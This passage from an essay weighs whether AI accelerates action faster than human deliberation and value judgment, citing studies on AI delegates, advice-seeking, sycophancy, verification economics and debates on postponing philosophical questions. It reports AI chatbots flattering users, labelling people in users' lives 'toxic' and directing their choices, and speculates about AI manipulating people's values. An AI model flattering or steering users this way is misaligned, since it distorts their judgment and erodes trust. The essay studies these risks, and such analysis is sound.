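Everyone spent the same seven minutes, so the experiment measured quality, not time saved. The chatbot would still have sped up deliberation if groups without it needed longer to discuss the policy equally well. Researchers could test this by giving those groups an extra ten, twenty or forty minutes and seeing when they caught up. They might catch up quickly. During the first seven minutes, 30 percent of chatbot users changed their position on the policy, compared with 17 percent of video watchers. But the video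 watchers changed their minds more during the discussion, and by the end the average change was about the same. The chatbot seems to have produced early some of the change that discussion would have produced anyway.

### The hours that stay at human speed

Making some steps much faster may not shorten the whole process much. Suppose the ministry's deliberation takes 100 hours, and AI makes the first three steps 20 times faster but doesn't speed up the other two.

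| Step | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | 30 | 1.5 |
| Finding arguments | 10 | 0.5 |
| Hearing others | 20 | 1 |
| Reflecting | 15 | 15 |
| Reaching a decision others accept | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 43 |

The whole deliberation is only 2.3 times faster. In general, if AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

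If AI can speed up 60 percent of a deliberation (f = 0.6), even an infinitely fast AI would make the whole deliberation only 2.5 times faster. To make it ten times faster, AI would have to speed up more than 90 percent of it.

The same formula applies to execution, so instant route planning barely shortens a vaccination round. AI therefore doesn't automatically speed up execution more than deliberation, and in this example it speeds up deliberation more. But people can keep shortening the slow part of execution, for example by buying more vans or making a vaccine that needs one dose instead of two. Nobody knows how to make people think 20 times faster. In software, where computers can already do most of the steps, the slow part of execution may become very small.

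MacAskill and Moorhouse centre their argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on AI speeding up technology more than human deliberation. If everything sped up equally, history would unfold the same way, only sooner. But people's thoughts, conversations and learning are hard to speed up, and many institutions keep to rigid schedules. They illustrate a tenfold acceleration of technology by imagining the last hundred years with the same inventions but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They expect AI advisers to help, perhaps significantly, but think that human brains and institutional schedules would still slow decisions. If AI made deliberation 2.3 times faster, the waking day in their example would in effect grow to just under four hours.

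They also compress the Cuban Missile Crisis tenfold, to 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Better intelligence reports might have helped. But each government also needed time to see how the other responded, which an AI adviser to one of them couldn't have supplied.

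Schedules are easier to change than brains. A parliament could cut a twelve-week consultation to a weekend, but people in remote villages need those weeks to hear about a plan, talk it over and object. The shorter consultation would produce a decision sooner and give them less reason to accept it.

More people could also deliberate at once. Enríquez and colleagues note that citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of the public considers an issue, usually have only 50 to 200 members. Trained facilitators and venues are expensive, and AI could do some of the facilitators' work. If 50 million adults in a country each gave ten hours a year, on average, to such assemblies, that would be enough for 100,000 assemblies of 100 people who each spend 50 hours on one question. The country could consider far more questions in a year, but no single assembly would finish sooner, so this wouldn't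 help much in a crisis. People would also have to accept decisions from assemblies they hadn't attended, about questions they might not have heard of.

### Sending an AI delegate

The ministry could also hand some of the remaining 40 hours to AI. If AI delegates took over 30 of them and worked 20 times as fast as people, the deliberation would take 14.5 hours, making it almost seven times as fast as without AI. If they took over all 40, it would be 20 times as fast, but people would no longer do any of the reflecting.

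Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) argue in *Habermolt* that AI mediators save time for the mediator but not for the participants, who still have to read, write and come back. They built a public website to try to speed up the participants' part too. There, an AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It can then join deliberations on its own, state an opinion for the user, propose joint statements and rank other agents' proposals. The user can correct any of this later.

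The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. Low and colleagues measured the similarity between opinions in the same deliberation on a scale where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more unusual views. But it suggests that some agents' opinions reflected what the language model usually writes about a topic more than what their users thought.

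Users could fix this with corrections, but only eight of the 91 whose agents had submitted opinions through the site's own system ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted, or may never have looked at it.

The joint statements were hard to act on. Two AI judges rated how well each statement represented the agents and, from 1 to 5, how easily someone could act on it. Of the ten methods that Low and colleagues compared, the site's own produced the most representative statements, but they scored only 2.2 and 1.5 for how easily someone could act on them. Every delegate might endorse "share the doses fairly", for example, but the ministry couldn't use that to decide what to do about the nurses. Asking a single model to be specific raised the scores to 3.9 and 2.9, but its statements represented the agents less well.

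Better delegates might overcome all of this. Suppose each one reached the same conclusion its user would have reached after 40 hours of discussion, which the ministry could check by holding the discussion with a sample of users. Some users would then be happy to treat the delegate's conclusion as their own, much as people let a spouse who knows their tastes choose a restaurant.

But a user who had skipped the discussion wouldn't know the reasons for the conclusion. She couldn't explain it to a neighbour whose grandmother has to wait for a dose, and she might not accept it if her own family had to wait. Her views wouldn't have changed either, so she would bring no lessons from this decision to the next one. Low and colleagues point out that a central purpose of deliberation is to change the people who take part, but they leave open whether delegates can do that for people who weren't there.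 A delegate might therefore accurately predict what a person would conclude before she has reached that conclusion herself.

### When advice replaces reflection

People can also hand over their judgment by asking a chatbot what to do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for two kinds of problem: conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, and ones in which users handed over moral judgments or decisions that depended on their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Milder cases were more common where values matter most. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate problem of either kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

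In some of these conversations, Claude labelled people the user knew "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without asking what the user cared about. Some users sent messages Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The study mostly measured the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues found no clear case in which a user had adopted a value judgment at odds with their own values. That is only mildly reassuring, because someone who has taken on an AI's values has no reason to come back and complain. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This might mean that people like having decisions made for them, or that the advice was good. The study can't distinguish between the two, and it doesn't compare Claude with the friends and relatives people would otherwise have asked.

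Flattery could make AI advice worse for deliberation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. They also had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot felt about 25 percent more in the right than those who got an unflattering one, were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends, and trusted the chatbot more. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint of the same title, also found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person and their point of view, which the users needed help considering.

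People who use sycophantic AI might also be less inclined to hear another person's view from them directly, since *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that effect in its title. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes another experiment in which flattering AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

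However, Cheng and colleagues compared flattering AI with unflattering AI, so their experiments don't show whether people would have judged better without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared decisions made with and without AI. In the study, 1,500 people faced decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much money to share with someone else, and whether to support a public policy. Each person said which way they were leaning, either chatted with an AI or didn't, and then decided.

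The AI flattered people, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. But people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than they did without AI, by 0.22 standard deviations. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the AI to flatter more, people converged less, but they still didn't end up significantly further apart than without AI. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent wrongly expected the AI to push people apart.

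When a task had a correct answer, AI advice also made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. The advice increased agreement on moral decisions about as much as on others, but the moral result is harder to interpret, because two people's views can converge when they learn the same relevant facts or when both drift towards the AI's opinion.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that people converged more when the AI stated more facts and opposing arguments, but not when they chatted for longer or the AI asked them more questions. This suggests that the AI helped mostly by supplying information and arguments quickly, and did little to deepen people's reflection. Li and colleagues' chatbot did seem to help people reflect, but they had designed it to ask questions without steering anyone, while ordinary chatbots are designed to answer questions.

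Companies may have little reason to make chatbots less flattering. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to a flattering chatbot than to an unflattering one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found extra flattery less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary amount. Today's chatbots may already flatter about as much as their users like, which is more than is good for someone deciding whether to apologise.

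## What happens when judgment lags behind execution?

When judgment is slower than execution, the result depends on whether anyone can act without waiting for it.

Suppose a health ministry's planners write 100 delivery plans a month, and its officials have just enough time to review them all. AI then raises the planners' output eightfold, to 800 a month, the same increase as in the code Anthropic's engineers merge. But it raises the number of plans officials can review by only half, to 150.

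If every plan needs an official's signature, the ministry carries out 150 plans a month. The other 650 join a queue, which reaches 7,800 plans after a year. The ministry as a whole works 1.5 times as fast as before, and making the planners even faster wouldn't change that. Villages may wait months for sound plans.

If planners can skip the signature, the ministry carries out all 800 plans but officials review only 150 of them, so the share reviewed falls from 100 percent to about 19 percent. Suppose 2 percent of plans have a serious fault, and officials notice every fault in the plans they review. Before AI, no faulty plan went ahead, but now 13 a month do. Officials can reduce that number by reviewing the plans that look riskiest. If the 150 riskiest-looking plans include 12 of the month's 16 faulty ones, only four go ahead. Officials could also sign all 800 after spending a fifth of the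 usual time on each. That would formally keep the rule that every plan needs approval, but many signatures would be little evidence that the plan was sound.

### Judgment as the weakest link

Economists have studied the case in which execution has to wait. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy with "weak links", tasks that hold back total output however much people produce of everything else. Output is

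Y = (Σᵢ αᵢ · Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the amount of task *i* that gets done, αᵢ is the task's weight, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes every task essential.

The ministry has two tasks, planning and approving. If they have equal weights and σ is ½, the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (½/planning + ½/approving)

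which works just like the formula for a deliberation that AI speeds up only in part. With planning at 8 and approving at 1.5, output is about 2.5 times its old level. With infinitely fast planning it is 3. As σ falls towards zero, output falls towards that of the slower task, 1.5, which is what happens when every plan needs a signature.

Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to the American economy and estimate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving at the same rate. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in the model reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth in the model explodes, but not until about 2060.

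*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) illustrates why the gains take so long. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide "what matrix to invert, what hypothesis to test".

These dates are very uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic". In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario.

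A long delay could be good news. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026), summarizing a talk on an earlier version of the model, puts explosive growth 75 years away and adds that humanity "may have time to solve its problems", including AI's existential risks. On this view, slow judgment delays explosive growth without anyone having to intervene.

That seems too optimistic about value judgment. Nobody can run an experiment without first choosing a hypothesis, but the ministry's vans can deliver doses whether or not anyone has thought about who should get them first. The routing software needs some target, and "doses delivered on time" will do. Slow value judgment therefore delays execution only where a law, a procedure or somebody's conscience makes people wait for that step. Elsewhere the economy can grow as fast as its other constraints allow, towards goals that nobody has examined.

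Jones also points out that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even though they slow down the benefits. A chain is useful only if every link holds, but someone who wants to do damage only has to break one. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering would add little to growth, yet it could help a criminal hack the financial system or a virology lab.

### When does it pay to skip the review?

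*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini and two co-authors, models the case in which people can act without approval. Every task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and data grow, and a cost to verify, which is

c = w · t / S

Here *w* is an expert reviewer's wage, *t* is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was good, and *S* is the reviewer's experience. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was sensible. Experience helps because an expert can often foresee the outcome, but experts are expensive. If a reviewer has twice the experience but earns three times the wage, verification costs 50 percent more.

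Catalini and his co-authors expect more and more tasks to be cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. In their model, firms automate a task when AI costs less than a worker, but they can afford to verify the AI's work only if doing so costs less than the task's safety is worth to them. When verification is too expensive, using AI without checking it becomes "privately rational" because the firm keeps the gains while other people bear much of the harm.

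For example, suppose a delivery company can have a plan reviewed for $40,000. Without the review, there is a 1 percent chance of a $10 million loss, so the expected loss is $100,000 and the review is worth its cost. But if most of the loss would fall on patients and the company would pay only a fifth, its own expected loss is $20,000, so it saves $20,000 on average by skipping the review. A law that made the company pay more than 40 percent of the loss would make the review worth its cost to the company.

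Competition makes this worse. Suppose the review also takes a month, and the delay would lose the company a contract worth $50,000 in profit to a rival that skips review. Reviewing now costs $90,000, so the company will review only if it is liable for more than 90 percent of the loss. If every rival has to review its plans too, the company no longer loses the contract by reviewing, and 40 percent is enough again.

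Competition is most likely to push people into skipping approval when their rivals can skip it, when customers can't tell who skipped it, and when the harm falls on somebody else. Competition has less effect where the law can enforce the wait. A drug company that designs medicines ten times as fast still can't legally sell them until a regulator approves them, so the medicines pile up at the regulator. The company may then lobby for quicker approvals.

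No regulator stands above countries in this way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that if a technology brings growth but is dangerous, the countries most willing to take shortcuts on safety could get ahead, and more conscientious ones might lower their standards to keep up. AI companies describe similar pressures. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but thinks pausing alone would mostly change who is in front. It also thinks a joint slowdown would be harder to verify than an arms treaty, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

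The model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes the debatable assumption that human time limits verification. If AI could check AI's work reliably, review capacity might grow as fast as output. The paper argues that an AI reviewer tends to share the blind spots of the AI it reviews. Research on correlated errors between models gives this some support, but it doesn't show that AI review is useless.

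The supply of human reviewers could also shrink. People learn to review work by doing it, and AI is taking over the routine tasks that beginners used to practise on. The paper cites a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. It suggests replacing the lost practice with simulations, building tools that summarise an AI agent's behaviour so an expert can check it quickly, and designing agents to fall back on cautious behaviour when nobody can check them. These measures would help a reviewer find faults, but they wouldn't help the ministry decide what counts as a fault when the dispute is about who goes first.

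### Where people have fallen behind

In several cases, people are already struggling to keep up with AI's output. Most of these cases are about checking work, and it is hard to find one that is clearly about values.

Human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the company's codebase. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is an improvement, because all of those bugs had got past staff, but most would still have got through. Anthropic describes them as mistakes its engineers missed in code they had written. Claude now writes most of the code, and the test is weak evidence of how often Claude would catch its own mistakes.

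Anthropic has a second backlog, which is closer to a lack of judgment. Staff working with Claude come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. Choosing among them takes instrumental judgment about which will serve the company's goals. Here approval does limit the pace, because work on an idea doesn't continue unless someone picks it up.

In computer security, the lag is between two kinds of execution, finding flaws and patching them. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, and Anthropic says that the bottleneck in defending software has moved from finding flaws to patching them. Judgment has little to do with this lag, since nobody doubts that the flaws are bad. But it shows that leaving work in a queue isn't always safe, because the software keeps running while it waits for a patch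 and an attacker needs only one flaw.

In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) writes that papers produced almost entirely by AI and good enough for major theoretical computer science conferences are becoming more frequent. Feige adds that AI can also make reviewing faster and better, so reviewers may be able to keep up with at least part of the increase.

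Some conferences already use AI for part of the checking. STOC, a major conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors optional automated feedback for its 2026 edition, and AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, gives every submission for 2027 an AI-generated review focused on factual correctness. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, instead reduces the demand for reviewing by limiting submissions from groups of authors who don't supply a reviewer. It reports that many of these papers contain low-quality or AI-generated material. In the previous year, such papers that reached full review were accepted about half as often as papers by program committee members. But many were excellent, so the limit will probably keep out some good work.

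AI can probably take over much of the checking of proofs. But reviewers also decide whether a correct result is interesting enough to publish, and a proof checker can't judge that. If AI keeps making correct papers easier to produce, judging which ones are interesting will take up more of the reviewers' time. Authors can post a paper online the day they finish it, without waiting for the reviewers' decision.

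The evidence from offices is less specific. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) describes an eight-month study in which AI tools made productivity surge but also brought cognitive fatigue and unsustainable hours. Longer hours can help review keep up with output for a short time, but tired reviewers miss more. The finding is about workload in general, so it doesn't show whether people were tired from checking AI's work, deciding what to do with it, or simply doing more.

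A failure of value judgment might not leave such visible signs. The best example may be the moral status of AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to build vast numbers of AIs without knowing or agreeing whether they are sentient. A company can release a model without answering that question, so no queue forms, and a wrong answer doesn't make the model crash or work less well. The company also has a financial reason to train its models to deny being sentient, whether or not they are.

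### Can the hard questions wait?

Perhaps a lag in value judgment does little harm, because most philosophical questions can wait. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended a view like this in a discussion with Wei Dai under Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). Dai had argued that AI helps first with the activities people understand best in mathematical terms, such as scientific computation, proofs and chess, and that moral philosophy would be one of the last to benefit, because people understand so little about how they do it.

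Christiano accepted that AI might advance physical technology more than philosophy, but thought Dai overestimated the effect. His "current tentative view" was that the total loss from philosophical error would be "modest over the next subjective century". He was not very confident in either opinion, but was much surer that philosophy and the control of AI were separate problems, and that worries about philosophy shouldn't delay work on control.

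A lot depends on the word "subjective". Christiano seems to have meant a century's worth of thinking and experience, which AI could fit into far fewer years on the calendar. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that once AI does as much research as all human researchers together, its research effort will go on growing at least 25-fold a year. If human effort stays constant at 1 a year, the total after *t* years is

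t + (25ᵗ − 1) / ln 25

which reaches 100 when *t* is about 1.8. A century of research at today's pace would then take less than two years. If that is the kind of century Christiano had in mind, his reassurance doesn't last long. But some of the extra thinking could go into philosophy, and then people would also discover their mistakes sooner. The reassurance is strongest if AI turns out to be good at philosophy, which is what Dai doubted.

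Carlsmith gives a fuller argument for patience. People get philosophical questions wrong all the time, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a remark was dishonest, and life goes on. These mistakes can do harm, but the harm is existential only if they put us on the wrong path more or less permanently. The hardest cases also often matter less. Someone who values life may be unable to say whether a self-replicating computer pattern is alive, but the features that make it a doubtful case also make it less like the things they cared about. And an AI that doesn't know how to handle a philosophical question can often just ask.

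Carlsmith therefore thinks that people have to get the next steps right but needn't see the whole route in advance. He suggests that developers first build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, which takes little philosophical sophistication because killing everyone is obviously unacceptable. People can then use those AIs to help with the subtler questions.

If he is right, the important number is how many irreversible choices people make before they understand the first. Suppose a society makes one such choice every ten years and needs 20 years to see what was wrong with it. It will have made two choices by the time it understands the first. If AI makes the choices ten times as frequent and understanding twice as fast, the society will make one a year and need ten years to understand it, so the number will be ten. That is a fivefold increase, which is the speed-up in execution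 divided by the speed-up in judgment. If both had sped up tenfold, the number would still be two. If people could undo all the choices, a large lag would cause some bad years but wouldn't ruin the future.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring more irreversible choices. A regime could staff its army and civil service with permanently loyal AIs, and countries could sign treaties that AI enforces even after both sides regret them. They accept that some problems can wait. They see little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find, and limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably come late. But they reject a general policy of leaving everything except the control of AI to a future superintelligence.

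One of their reasons is that some problems arrive before the AI that could help solve them. A group may need only moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country. If it succeeds, it will also control the more advanced AI that might have advised everyone else on how to stop it.

Another consequence is that some options disappear. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, and one of them has a 20 percent chance of winning. It might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of having them all. If it values resources by their square root, the guarantee is worth √20, or about 4.5, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × √100, or 2. It would sign a treaty to share, and so would its rival, for the same reason. Once one of them has won, keeping everything is worth 10 to it, and it no longer has a selfish reason to sign, even if better philosophy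 has by then shown everyone what a fair division looks like.

Early decisions can also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. They suggest an agreement that nobody should send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for now or without widespread approval. This would delay a decision that one country could otherwise make alone, and countries could agree to it before knowing how humanity ought to share out the stars.

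This fits Carlsmith's advice, since deciding which questions to keep open is one of the next few steps. The two differ mainly on how many of the steps are urgent. Carlsmith worries most about manipulation, which people can't leave until they have advanced AIs to help, because those AIs could already manipulate them.

### Will people's values survive the wait?

Postponing a question means trusting whoever answers it later. Wei Dai has described futures in which that trust would be justified. In one, everybody agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before space colonization, and people spend thousands or even millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with AI's help. In another, AIs do what their users want, and some users care about getting philosophy right.

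In the 2019 exchange with Rohin Shah, Dai doubted that the second future would work out, because AI might corrupt people's values before they had used those values to settle anything. The corruption could be accidental, for example if an AI's constant questions changed the person answering them, or it could be deliberate. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that governments and others already spend around ten billion dollars a year on propaganda, and AI could write a different argument for every reader.

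Some evidence suggests that AI can change stubborn beliefs. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. If a short conversation can weaken a stubborn false belief, one with a different aim might weaken a true one. It is less clear that AI can change values as easily, since conspiracy theories make factual claims that it can refute. People who know that AI is persuasive may also stop listening to it altogether, which would protect their values but deprive them of good advice.

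Shah saw deliberate corruption mainly as an incentive problem that laws and policy could address. He hoped that careful overseers would hold most of the power, and that governance would keep ordinary users from doing much harm to everyone else. Dai objected that companies compete for users, so their AIs will tend to give careless users what they ask for, and that if overseers did hold most of the power, it could corrupt them too.

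Dai also thought that corruption of people's values before there was a safeguard would probably never be undone. Most of Carlsmith's examples, such as misclassifying a hot dog, are different because people can correct them. People whose values have been corrupted don't want to change them back. Shah offered some evidence from history, where philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than technology has upset it. He admitted that this wasn't a very good argument, because if our ancestors' values had been corrupted, we wouldn't see it as corruption.

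The disagreement with Christiano and Carlsmith is therefore partly about how philosophical mistakes get corrected. If people stay about as able to notice mistakes as they are now, a lag of some decades looks survivable, as long as they avoid irreversible choices in the meantime. But waiting is risky if that ability can decay, even when nobody makes big decisions.

Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, later concluded that AI development probably has to stop for a long time, perhaps several decades. Otherwise, Dai thinks, people probably won't reduce all the risks other than AI takeover to an acceptable level. One such risk is to the welfare of AIs, and protecting it may depend on understanding consciousness. A pause would delay new models to give people's judgment time to catch up. But it wouldn't protect people's values from existing models, which people would keep consulting during the pause.
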